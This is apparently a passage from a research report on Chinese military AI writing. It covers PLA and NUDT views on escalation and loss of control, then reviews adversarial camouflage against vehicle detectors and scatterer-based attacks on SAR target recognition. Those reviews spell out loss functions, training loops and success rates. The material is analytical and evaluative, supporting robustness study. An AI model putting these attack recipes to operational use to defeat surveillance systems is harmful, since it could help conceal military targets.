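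For its list of problems that specialists abroad discuss, the team cites a 2025 RAND paper by Chase and Marcellino, who are also two of the study's four authors. That paper is about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, while the Chinese articles are mostly about drones, radars and missiles. Many American engineers who write about those subjects would probably also mention few of the problems on the list.

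### Testing the explanations against the earlier articles

Bresnick's articles from 2020 to 2022 conflict with the RAND finding most clearly on escalation. He reports that most of the scholars he cites thought new military technologies could undermine strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and making escalation harder to control. The conflict is only partial on loss of control. Du Jin and Zhang Guyue feared that people might not be able to control AI fully, but Bresnick does not indicate that they meant a system pursuing its own aims.

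The two studies barely overlap on weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese authors Bresnick studied worried about AI in states' existing nuclear forces and about terrorists getting AI-enabled equipment. Neither concern covers AI helping more countries or groups build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Bresnick's categories do not include political reliability, so his study cannot be used to test that part.

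The earlier articles suggest that two of RAND's explanations are too simple. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun wrote about escalation in 2022, so not all PLA authors are unaware of it. The subject has also appeared outside internal journals. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a policy brief on Chinese views of AI and nuclear weapons, cites a July 2021 *PLA Daily* article whose title calls AI a key variable for global strategic stability.

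The PLA's attitude could have changed after 2022, but the two studies are poor evidence of a change because they differ in so many other ways. Six of Bresnick's seven pairs of search terms contained "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects tend to write about escalation. The seventh pair, "weapon" with "artificial intelligence", is much broader and may have produced most of his results, so they could lean less toward escalation than the list of terms suggests.

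The studies also differ in the journals they cover. None of the seven journals that supplied the most articles to Bresnick's group of 59 is on RAND's list of 16. The top journal, 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology* in his translation), supplied nine, including Niu and Wang's article on arms control and one by Han Hongtao (2022) on AI in nuclear combat systems. Wang and colleagues cite two articles from 国防科技 but did not review it systematically. Their list also omits *Foreign Affairs Review*, where Zhang and Du published. For some articles, they had to rely on abstracts or summaries, and an abstract about controlling a drone swarm is unlikely to mention a warning about escalation at the end of the article.

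Their search of *PLA Daily* is better evidence, because a newspaper commentary is a natural place for an officer to raise such worries. But the article by Pei, Shi and Huo that foresees unmanned systems as the main actors in war, which Wang and colleagues themselves quote, appeared in *PLA Daily* in September 2024. Pei, Shi and Huo argued that if "an individual hegemonic country", almost certainly the United States, widely deployed autonomous weapons, it would have less reason to hold back from intervening in a region, and the threshold for military action would fall. This argument about how wars start comes close to the subject that the RAND team found neglected.

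Civilian scholars kept writing on the subject throughout. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), both at universities in Shanghai, argued that the US military's adoption of AI could lead to pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalating crises. Their article appeared during the period RAND studied, but not in a journal RAND reviewed. It is consistent with the PLA leaving these questions to civilians, but equally consistent with the PLA discussing them privately, since a restriction on what officers publish need not apply to professors.

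Yuan describes similar fears among Chinese analysts, including that AI could shorten the time for a decision and that its "black box" nature would make it hard for either side in a crisis to predict what the other's systems will do. Some of Yuan's sources are articles that Bresnick had already used, so this is only partly new evidence. Not everyone shares these fears. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian academics, argued in a 2020 Peking University journal article, which Bresnick also cites, that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact.

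The simplest explanation is that the two studies sampled different kinds of writing. Engineers write about making AI work, while specialists in strategy and law write about what happens if it does. A simple check would be to run Bresnick's search terms on 国防科技 for 2024 and 2025. If articles on escalation still appeared at the old rate, RAND's list of journals would mostly explain why the topic is missing from its study. If they had disappeared, secrecy or a change of policy would become a more likely explanation.

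### What NUDT authors have written about control

NUDT has had specialists on these questions for years. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre, for a journal hosted by Peking University. They said its central question was whether people should let machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. They thought Scharre's perspective had limitations but recommended the book as a useful reference. Zhu directed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy, and Long was a master's student. A Long Kun, probably the same person, later wrote an article with Xu Nengwu (2022) on the international risks of military AI and how to govern them. Bresnick's sample also includes that article.

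The work of Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang supports the idea that subject and journal explain much of the gap. RAND cites a 2024 article by two people with the same names, about teaching cases for courses on human-machine cooperation. If they are the same people, they wrote about unpredictable autonomous weapons in 2021, but the article RAND cites is on a different subject. They may well belong to NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, whose publications the RAND team reviewed, though neither study says so.

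Writers who worried about control did not usually oppose military AI. Those Bresnick reviewed often called AI a "double-edged sword" but still seemed to favor developing it as the PLA's best chance of winning. He mentions only one who explicitly urged caution in applying it. Pei, Shi and Huo blame the danger on American weapons, but the future they describe for unmanned forces would include China's own. A warning from an NUDT author is therefore weak evidence that the PLA will hold back on military AI, though it may be good evidence that the PLA wants systems it can control.

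A December 2025 NUDT paper bears on the subject but doesn't mention AI in its title or abstract, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss it. Morris, Gao and Cheng summarize the paper, by Chen Ye, Ma Xiaojuan and Wen Jie of NUDT's College of International Studies, in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. It proposes a method for judging an adversary's intentions when signs of a threat appear, based on how the adversary perceives the situation, what motivates it and how it is likely to act. Misreading those intentions is a well-known cause of escalation. According to the same newsletter, China's November 2025 arms control white paper, its first in two decades, covers emerging fields, including military AI, considerably more extensively than the 2005 edition did.

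It is still unclear whether NUDT or AMS authors have started to write more about loss of control since July 2025, when RAND's sample ends. Judging by their titles, two Chinese articles from 2026 that Yuan cites are about older ambitions. One is about how AI could speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and the other is about what generative AI could do for future warfare.

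## Vehicle camouflage against object detectors at the Academy of Military Sciences

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels it. Software that looks for vehicles in drone or surveillance footage needs a detector, because a classifier gives one label to the whole image. Researchers at the AMS Defense Innovation Institute have worked on hiding cars from detectors since at least 2021, when they and a colleague at Zhejiang University released *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack). The paper appeared in 2022 at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

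In the team's own tests, the pattern cut correct detections by more than half. Two other teams later retested it and found it much less effective. In one retest, a detector detected the painted car almost as easily as an ordinary one.

### Why the pattern covers the whole car

Many earlier attacks used a patch, a printed picture that fools a detector when the camera sees it roughly face on. A patch works well on a stop sign, which is flat and read from one side. But a camera can see a car from any direction, and a patch on the hood isn't visible from behind.

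Other researchers had already tried painting the car itself. CAMOU optimized one small tile and repeated it over the bodywork, while DAS (Dual Attention Suppression) optimized a pattern for the roof, hood and doors only. *FCA* optimized the colors of the whole body except the glass, tires and lights, so some of the pattern is visible from every direction, and a tree or another car in front hides only part of it.

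### How the attack works

The attack needs a 3D model of the car, a set of simulated street scenes, and a detector whose inner workings the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues used YOLO-V3, so the training was a white-box attack. The texture, meaning the colors on the surface of the 3D model, starts as random noise. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The program takes a simulated scene *X* that contains the car. A separate neural network marks the car's pixels, which produces a mask *m* with the value 1 on the car and 0 everywhere else.
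2. A renderer draws the 3D car with the current texture, as seen from the same camera position. This gives a picture *O* of the painted car.
3. The program pastes the painted car over the original one: *I* = *m* · *O* + (1 − *m*) · *X*.
4. YOLO-V3 examines the combined picture *I*. The program calculates how well the detector did and changes the texture so that it does worse.

The fourth step requires a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how a small change in any color on the car would change the picture and, in turn, the detector's output. Ordinary graphics software produces more realistic pictures but does not provide this calculation. Wang and colleagues therefore used a simpler renderer, and the later retests suggest that this was the method's main weakness.

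The quantity that training tries to reduce has four parts:

*L* = 0.05 *L*(overlap) + 1.0 *L*(objectness) + 0.5 *L*(class) + 1.0 *L*(smoothness)

Overlap is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size share half their area, the overlap is one third, which is below the usual threshold of one half for a correct detection. Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and the class score is the probability it gives to "car". The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels, so lowering it removes speckle and makes the pattern look more natural.

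The team also tested the terms separately, measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of cars that a detector found before the repaint but missed or mislabeled afterward. Objectness, which shares the highest weight with smoothness, was the least effective of the three attack terms alone, with a success rate of 46 percent against YOLO-V5. Overlap alone reached 91 percent against YOLO-V5 but only about 55 percent against two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Combining the three attack terms gave a slightly lower rate than overlap alone on YOLO-V5, 89 percent, but a much higher rate on the other two, about 75 percent. Adding smoothness lowered the success rate by around one percentage point.

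### Results in simulation

The scenes came from CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. Wang and colleagues reused the DAS team's images, 12,500 for training and 3,000 for testing, which show the car from various angles and distances. They then tested the finished texture on four detectors that had played no part in training, which makes these black-box results. The figures are the percentage of correct detections:

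| Detector | Normal car | FCA | Drop (points) | Best rival, DAS-full | FCA's lead over rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92.07 | 32.07 | 60.00 | 60.52 | 28.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.04 | 34.00 | 52.04 | 51.43 | 17.43 |
| SSD | 81.54 | 28.67 | 52.87 | 49.93 | 21.26 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.24 | 30.80 | 58.44 | 52.07 | 21.27 |

These were large effects for 2021. But the four detectors date from 2015 to 2021, and all were trained on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs.

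DAS-full, the best rival, is the *FCA* team's own extension of DAS to the whole car. On YOLO-V5, the original DAS left correct detection at 72.58 percent. Extending it to the whole car lowered that by about 12 points, and switching to FCA lowered it by another 28. Full coverage therefore explains roughly 30 percent of FCA's advantage over DAS on that detector, and a little under half on SSD and Mask R-CNN. The rest comes from other differences, probably including that Wang and colleagues targeted a detector's outputs, while the DAS team focused mainly on classifiers.

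More importantly, the team did not test a car painted in a random pattern. Detectors learn from pictures of ordinary cars, so any unusual paint job might confuse them. Without that test, the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from optimizing the pattern.

The team ran two further tests against YOLO-V5, one on viewpoint and one on occlusion. For the viewpoint test, it drew 4,320 pictures of the car from all around, at six distances and from camera angles up to 50 degrees above it. The success rate was 100 percent in many groups, and the lowest was 68.6 percent, at a middle distance. These results support the claim that the pattern works from many directions.

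The occlusion results are harder to interpret. At the two longer distances, the attack succeeded on about 62 percent of lightly hidden cars and 73 to 79 percent of cars that were at least 70 percent hidden, although hiding most of the paint should weaken it. The most likely explanation is that a mostly hidden car is already hard to detect, so a small extra disturbance is enough to make the detector miss it. Both tests used images from the same simple renderer that had produced the texture, and the viewpoint test had no background scenery.

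The abstract also says that the attack generalizes to different vehicles. None of the tables gives results for a second simulated car.

### The toy car

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed the pattern on an office laser printer, cut it out and stuck it on a toy car. They put this down to limited funds and conditions, and the DAS team had done the same. They took 144 pictures with a phone, presumably two for each of the 72 combinations of eight directions, three distances and three settings.

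| Detector | Normal toy car | FCA | CAMOU | DAS-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 100 | 65.28 | 72.22 | 94.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.89 | 24.31 | 44.44 | 43.06 |
| SSD | 78.47 | 29.17 | 40.97 | 43.75 |
| Mask R-CNN | 96.53 | 29.17 | 53.48 | 45.83 |

The average drop is 54 points, close to the simulated one, but the results differ widely between detectors. YOLO-V5 still found the painted toy in about two thirds of the 144 pictures, only 10 fewer than with CAMOU, the older method with the repeated tile. The pattern did much better against the other three detectors. Its lead over CAMOU was also larger against them, but its lead over DAS-full was smaller.

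The test shows that the pattern can still work after being printed and photographed. It provides little evidence about a full-size vehicle outdoors, where there is glare and dirt and the camera is farther away. The test also did not compare the pattern with a random one.

### What other teams found

The strongest evidence against FCA comes from a South Korean paper. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the AMS team's published texture on the same model of car, an Audi E-Tron, in the same simulated town. The first test followed the original procedure and pasted the painted car into the scene. The second applied the texture to the car inside the simulator and rendered the car and scenery together in Unreal Engine 4, the game engine on which CARLA runs. The scenery came from the same engine in both tests, so the main change was realistic lighting on the car.

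They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed cars and false detections. YOLO-V3 scored 99.57 on the normal car. Its score fell to 52.05 on the pasted FCA car but recovered to 92.28 when the engine drew the car, so about 85 percent of the attack's effect disappeared.

Suryanto and colleagues blame reflections, which covered most of the pattern on shiny bodywork. The simple renderer cannot reproduce complex light and shadow, so the texture was not trained to work under them. Wang and colleagues trained the texture on YOLO-V3, so that should also have been the easiest detector to fool. The South Korean team used a different implementation of YOLO-V3, which may have weakened the attack somewhat, but this cannot explain the jump from 52 to 92 because they used the same implementation for both measurements.

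Their second test covered more camera positions and included the controls that *FCA* lacks. The scores are again average precision, so a lower number means a more successful pattern:

| Paint on the car | YOLO-V3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.67 | 92.20 | 87.84 | 94.30 |
| Random pattern | 70.01 | 79.01 | 74.41 | 69.09 |
| Simple camouflage | 60.26 | 59.48 | 58.71 | 67.21 |
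| FCA | 76.92 | 76.35 | 74.09 | 80.27 |
| ACTIVE | 19.52 | 33.56 | 41.70 | 45.08 |

FCA did worse than a random pattern on two detectors, slightly better on one and about the same on the fourth. A simple camouflage pattern not optimized against any detector beat FCA on all four.

The team was promoting a rival method, and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development employed two of the authors and helped fund the work. An assessment by another team is therefore useful, although neither fact makes the measurements wrong.

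Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), at the Harbin Institute of Technology's campus in Shenzhen, tested FCA in *RAUCA*, which also presents their own rival method. In a simulator with 16 combinations of sunlight and fog, they found FCA "only slightly better than random camouflage". On a scale from 0 to 1, YOLO-V3's average precision was 0.70 for the normal car, 0.623 for a random pattern and 0.555 for FCA. On Faster R-CNN, FCA and the random pattern were practically equal.

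FCA did better in their physical test. They stuck printed patterns on 1:12 models of the Audi and photographed each one 552 times, at different times of day and in fog from a smoke machine. YOLO-V3's average precision was 0.770 on the normal model, 0.493 with FCA, 0.231 with ACTIVE and 0.195 with their own pattern. The FCA texture therefore does make small models harder to detect, and *FCA*'s toy-car result was probably not due to chance.

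Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pattern worked better on models than in a realistic simulation because they happened to photograph the models from angles that favor an attack. Another possible reason is that printed paper reflects less light than car paint, which would remove the problem that Suryanto and colleagues identified. Neither team tested this. Zhou and colleagues also left the random pattern out of their physical test, so some of FCA's effect there may come from the car simply looking strange.

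In another experiment, they combined the attack terms from *FCA* with their own more realistic renderer and training images in varied weather. The resulting pattern lowered YOLO-V3's score to 0.331, close to the 0.304 their complete method achieved. The AMS team's choice of what to attack in the detector was therefore sound, and its poor results in simulation came mostly from how it rendered the car.

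### From a model to a military vehicle

An army that painted its vehicles with the published FCA texture would have little reason to expect detectors to miss them. Simple camouflage, which needs no computer, would work better, according to figures from Suryanto and colleagues.

Applying the paint would also be difficult. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, note that methods like FCA assign colors directly to the small flat faces that make up a 3D model. Reproducing such a texture fully requires either 3D-printing the whole object, which is no use for an existing vehicle, or spraying it with great precision, which is hard to do. Flattening the texture into sheets stretches it wherever the body curves. Liu and colleagues therefore plan the flat sheets before optimizing the pattern, so that the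 printed sheets fit the vehicle.

The texture is also specific to one model of car, so Suryanto and colleagues left FCA out of their tests on other vehicles. A military user would need a separate texture for each type of truck or launcher, and a new one after any change to its shape.

The opponent's equipment is also unknown. A military detector would probably have been trained on overhead images of military vehicles rather than on COCO, and its owner could add photographs of the painted vehicles to the training data after seeing them. A pattern made for ordinary cameras also gives no obvious protection against radar or thermal sensors.

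Camouflage against detectors may still work. When Suryanto and colleagues put their own pattern on a 1:10 model car, YOLO-V3's average precision fell from 90.83 to 8.75. The pattern was much less effective against YOLOv7, a newer detector, whose average precision fell from 95.00 to 48.75. Better rendering clearly helped, although these tests also used scale models.

### The 2022 survey

Several of the *FCA* researchers then reviewed the whole field in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022). It covered 69 papers, compared with 43 and 46 in two other reviews from around the same time. Unlike *FCA*, the survey has an author, Guijian Tang, who lists both the AMS institute and NUDT's aerospace college, which is direct evidence that at least one researcher links the two institutions.

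The survey sorts physical attacks into three types by what the attacker changes:

- a patch, which the attacker prints and sticks on an object or holds up
- a camouflage texture, which covers a 3D object such as a car or a piece of clothing
- light, for example from a projector or a laser, which leaves the object itself untouched.

It also describes three common ways to make an attack work in the physical world. The first is to optimize the pattern for its average effect over many random changes, such as in rotation, size and brightness, so that it does not depend on one exact view. The second is to penalize colors that a printer cannot reproduce. The third is to smooth the pattern, as in *FCA*, because a camera may fail to capture sharp differences between neighboring pixels.

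Most of the examples are civilian, such as glasses that fool face recognition, stickers on road signs and T-shirts that hide their wearer. A short passage on drone surveillance is more directly military. Wang and colleagues note growing attention to such attacks "in the military scenario" and contrast patches with the conventional camouflage net. They describe one study in which patches reduced a detector's performance on aerial images by 47 percent. Researchers in another study designed one patch for the roof of a moving car and one to lie around a parked car. The passage shows that Wang and colleagues knew of the military use, but it doesn't establish why they did the research.

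The survey acknowledges weaknesses in camouflage research, including the team's own. Most of the camouflage studies used small model cars, which the survey calls "far away from a realistic attack on the vehicle". It repeats another researcher's suggestion that detectors may fail on simulated images because they were not trained on any. It also reports an earlier criticism by Suryanto and colleagues that FCA ignores effects such as shadow, so the AMS researchers knew about the rendering problem before *ACTIVE* came out.

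The paper lists several unsolved problems. Most attacks assumed full knowledge of the target model, and few researchers had studied whether a physical attack also works on an unknown one. Tests used still photographs, although a real target moves and changes size in the camera's view. Some patterns were easy for people to notice. Each team also used its own images and procedure, which made results hard to compare, so the paper calls for a shared test in a simulator with fixed scenes and weather.

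Later researchers have worked on that last problem. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on detectors of vehicles, people and traffic signs, reports results separately by camera direction, height and distance. A vehicle camouflage paper that relies only on its own photographs of toy cars is now easier to criticize than *FCA* was in 2021.

### Work since 2024

The clearest lead to newer work by the group concerns thermal cameras, which form images from heat and so work in the dark. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) cites *FCA* and two articles from the journal *Neural Networks*. One article describes an attack on thermal detectors with "infrared blocks" that works from several viewpoints without access to the model, and the other uses "infrared curves" against pedestrian detectors. Both list a W. Yao and a T. Jiang among their authors.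 These are probably Wen Yao and Tingsong Jiang of AMS, who were the corresponding authors on the 2022 survey, which has a section on thermal detectors. The citations don't give affiliations, so the title pages would have to confirm that the articles are AMS work.

If they do, the group moved on to hiding the heat that soldiers and vehicles give off at night, which ordinary paint patterns do not hide. This matters more to a military user than hiding a car from a daytime camera.

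A search by topic would also find two Chinese papers that, judging by their affiliations, should not be credited to AMS on present evidence. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper continues the same line of research, but its authors are at Beijing Forestry University, Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and none lists AMS. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) has contributors from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and a Chinese laboratory for complex system control.

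Defenses are the biggest gap in what is known about the group. The 2022 survey briefly mentions one, adding physical adversarial examples to a model's training data, which is a form of adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the standard version as two competing calculations. One searches for the change to an image that causes the largest error, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that error. This version allows only small changes to each pixel. Repainting a car changes its pixels far more, so a defender would also have to train on painted cars, preferably with several patterns and realistic lighting.

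Zhou and colleagues recommend the same approach for their own camouflage. It is unclear whether the AMS researchers have built and tested such a defense since 2024. The best way to find out is to search for Yao's and Jiang's papers in Chinese and English and check the affiliation on each.

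## Robust recognition of radar images at the National University of Defense Technology

NUDT researchers attack and defend models that identify vehicles and ships in synthetic aperture radar images, a task called automatic target recognition. In a 2022 simulation, adding three reflectors made a network misidentify targets 87 percent of the time on average. One network trained on such attacks still got more than half of the altered images wrong.

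### From echoes to an image

A SAR system transmits microwave pulses as it flies and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and comparing echoes from successive points on the flight path gives the position along that path. Software then combines the echoes into an image. A radar with bandwidth *B* can separate two objects if their distances from it differ by at least about *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light. For the radar that recorded MSTAR, the dataset that most of this research uses, *B* is 0.59 GHz and the minimum difference is about 25 centimeters.

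A tank in a SAR image looks little like a tank in a photograph. It appears as a few bright spots, where metal plates meet at an angle and send the radar pulse straight back, and a dark shadow where the pulse does not reach. Grainy speckle covers the rest, because the many small echoes within each pixel reinforce or cancel one another.

An attacker who has the image file can add a different small number to every pixel, but one standing next to a tank has much less control. A metal corner on the ground adds an echo, which the processing turns into a bright spot with fainter streaks, spread over several pixels in a fixed shape. Most pixel patterns that fool a network don't have this shape. To produce such a pattern, the attacker would have to adjust the echo from every patch of ground by a small, exact amount, or transmit false signals with the same effect. The radar's own noise and filtering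 could then erase the change.

### The 2021 review

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2021) reviews attacks and defenses in the Chinese *Journal of Radars*. Four of the five authors, including Sun Hao, belong to NUDT's State Key Laboratory of Complex Electromagnetic Environment Effects on Electronics and Information System. The fifth, Chen Jin, is at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. Both grants listed in the paper come from the civilian National Natural Science Foundation.

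The researchers still describe a partly military purpose. Satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can read in time to produce intelligence, so the researchers expect recognition software to run increasingly on equipment close to the sensor. They also cite limited bandwidth and electronic warfare as reasons. They state the military need much more plainly than *FCA*, the AMS paper on car camouflage, does.

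The review covers the risks at each stage of building a recognition system, from planning to deployment, but concentrates on poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, and evasion attacks, which alter the finished model's input. Sun and colleagues consider evasion the more serious threat in security work because outsiders can seldom reach the training data. They also argue that a pattern on the outside of a target is cheaper and more flexible than conventional electromagnetic stealth, but they give no figures.

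They divide defenses by who attacks the model. In an active defense, the developers attack their own model before anyone else does and fix the weaknesses they find. A passive defense responds to real attackers, for example by screening each incoming image. The screening software might run the image through several networks and look for disagreement, or alter the image slightly and check whether the answer changes. It might also compare the image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. Looking for disagreement between networks works well for altered images close to the boundary between two categories, but can miss those far from it.

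The review defines robustness in two ways. One is accuracy under attack, the share of images that a model still labels correctly after the worst change within a limit ε. The other is the average size of the smallest change that would flip the model's answer. Both are hard to measure because a real attack may not find the worst or smallest change, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

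The worked example, on ships, illustrates the problem. Sun and colleagues took 420 SAR images of container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers from a public dataset called FUSAR-Ship. They trained a network, ResNet101, on 80 percent of the images and attacked it on the rest:

| Attack | How it works | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step in the most harmful direction | 62.79 |
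| PGD | Many small steps, kept within the same limit as FGSM | 29.07 |
| DeepFool | Looks for the smallest change that works | 29.07 |
| C&W | Balances a small change against a wrong answer | 40.70 |
| HopSkipJump | Black-box, uses only the model's answers | 62.79 |
| One pixel | Black-box, changes a single pixel | 79.82 |

FGSM and PGD could both change each pixel by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The network was right 63 percent of the time against FGSM and 29 percent against PGD, because PGD searches harder for changes that cause errors.

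These numbers are rough. The split leaves only about 86 test images, so each image counts for more than a percentage point, and no whole number out of 86 gives 79.82 percent. The review does not give the network's accuracy on unaltered ships, so the drop in accuracy is unknown. The column for average confidence in wrong answers has values as high as 7.52, although a confidence cannot exceed 1. The team picked ResNet101 because it had done well in an earlier robustness study, so other networks might do worse.

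Sun and colleagues list three open problems. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The best defenses need a lot of labeled data, which is scarce for SAR, so the team wants methods that learn from unlabeled images. It tried one on ordinary aerial photographs. The review's evidence for this method is pictures showing which parts of the photographs the network responded to, with no accuracy figures.

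The third problem is an attack on several sensors at once, since an object that fools a camera may stand out on radar. The team altered one pixel at the same position in matching optical and SAR images of five types of terrain, such as forest and water. Accuracy fell from 92.36 to 30.98 percent for the optical model and from 81.24 to 42.07 percent for the SAR model. The images measured 32 by 32 pixels and the team placed nothing on the ground, so the result is better read as a reason to study the problem than as a demonstration of a usable attack.

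### Attacks built from reflectors

NUDT researchers published an attack designed for radar the following year. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) objected that most earlier work reused attacks designed for photographs. Four of the five authors list NUDT's College of Electronic Science, and the fifth, Li Liu, lists its college for systems engineering. The 16 in first author Bowen Peng's e-mail address suggests that he entered NUDT in 2016 and was probably still a student. A national research program, the national science foundation and a Changsha program for young talent funded the work.

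Their starting point is the scattering center, a spot on an object that returns a strong echo. At high radar frequencies, the echo of a whole vehicle is close to the sum of the echoes from a limited number of these spots. For the simplest kind of spot, the echo at frequency *f* and viewing angle φ is

*E*(*f*, φ) = *A* · exp[−j4π*f*(*x* cos φ + *y* sin φ)/*c*]

Here *A* is the strength of the echo, *x* and *y* give the position of the spot, and j is the square root of −1. The exponential encodes how far the wave has traveled, which is later used to place the spot in the image. The full model adds four numbers to describe the spot's length, its orientation and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. With different values, the same formula describes a sphere, a cylinder, an edge, or plates meeting at a corner.

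The attacker in the simulation can change only these numbers, so every alteration to the image has the form of an echo from a simple object. The program looks for the set of added scatterers Θ that makes the network's error as large as possible:

maximize *L*(*x* + *I*(Θ), *y*)

In this formula, *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, *I*(Θ) is the simulated image of the added scatterers, and *L* measures the network's error. The search goes as follows:

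1. The program creates 100 candidate sets of scatterers at random positions on the vehicle or in its shadow.
2. It simulates the image of each set and adds it to the original.
3. It calculates which small changes in strength, position and so on would increase the error, and makes them. It keeps a step that fails about half the time, to avoid getting stuck.
4. It repeats this up to 90 times, or stops once the network's confidence in the correct label drops below 10 percent.

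Peng and colleagues tested the attack on MSTAR, a dataset that a US military program released in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, armored carriers and a bulldozer. The team trained eight networks on 2,747 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal. The networks were 96 to 98 percent accurate on 2,425 test images taken at 15 degrees. The team then attacked 1,000 images that all eight had labeled correctly. One scatterer fooled the networks 53.7 percent of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1 percent and three 87.2 percent.

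Some pixel attacks initially succeeded more often than the scatterer attack, but rarely worked after ordinary image processing. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbors, cut the success rate of the C&W attack from 99.8 to 1.1 percent. The rate for the attack with three scatterers fell only from 87.2 to 62.7 percent. The group's earlier attack, which manipulates speckle, succeeded 77.0 percent of the time after filtering, under comparable limits. But scatterers correspond to something a person could build, while the speckle pattern does not.

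The 87 percent figure also depends on the attacker having white-box access. When Peng and colleagues designed three scatterers against one network and tried them on another, the average success rate was 25.7 percent. That is closer to what an enemy could expect, and it would still be a serious failure rate for a system that helps choose targets.

### Adversarial training and its costs

The main defense in this literature is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. In symbols, the developer looks for model settings θ that solve

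min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Peng and colleagues alternated between the two:

1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Attack each image using the model as it currently is. To save time, they used one candidate set of three scatterers and at most 20 steps.
3. Show the model the attacked images and adjust its settings so that it gives the correct labels.
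4. Repeat with the next batch. The attack has to start afresh each time, because the model has changed.

They trained a small radar network, AConvNet, in this way. For comparison, they trained a second copy on pixel changes found with PGD. The table gives the accuracy of each version in percent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
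| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on PGD, the standard method for photographs, gave almost no protection against scatterers, which supports the argument that radar needs its own attacks and defenses. But with training on scatterers, accuracy under PGD fell from 41.9 to 13.4 percent, a drawback the paper does not dwell on. Since each model resisted mainly the attack it was trained on, a developer who expects both kinds would presumably have to train on both, which the experiment did not test.

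Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, by 0.7 points for scatterers and 1.6 for PGD. MSTAR is an easy test, though, and the drop could well be larger where ordinary accuracy is not already close to 100 percent. Sun and colleagues had warned in 2021 that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data and takes too long on large datasets. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on efficient SAR recognition, states that adversarial training also often needs a wider or deeper network, which increases the computation required each time the model is used. That is awkward for the small computers on drones and satellites where Sun and colleagues expect these models to run.

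Later results from Fudan University, a civilian university in Shanghai, are less encouraging about this protection. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PGD examples from MSTAR and tested it against nine attacks, which still succeeded 44 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the method. The most effective was their own, which warps the image slightly, mostly in the background. They say it would be hard to carry out on a real radar and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible route.

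### An attacker who has only simulated data

Most of these experiments give the attacker either the victim's model or the data that trained it. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), also from NUDT, calls this unrealistic for a military system, whose owner would guard both. But an army that wants to hide its own vehicles knows their shape very well. It can simulate radar images of them and use the simulations to train a substitute model for a black-box attack.

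The team tested this on SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs real SAR images with simulated ones of the same objects. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 16 out of 255. Keeping the real images secret, so that the attacker had only simulated ones, cut the best average success rate against eleven models from about 80 percent to about 40 percent.

They also narrowed the gap by having the attacker add random noise to a copy of the simulated images and use the copy as a stand-in for the real data it lacks. If an attack designed on the clean simulations also works on the noisy ones, it is more likely to work on the real target, so the attacker can adjust the substitute model accordingly. Of the NUDT papers discussed here, this one probably makes the most realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. Its assumptions about what the attacker can do are less realistic, because the main tests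 again changed pixels in a file, although the team says the method can be combined with physical attacks.

### Larger datasets and the change of scene

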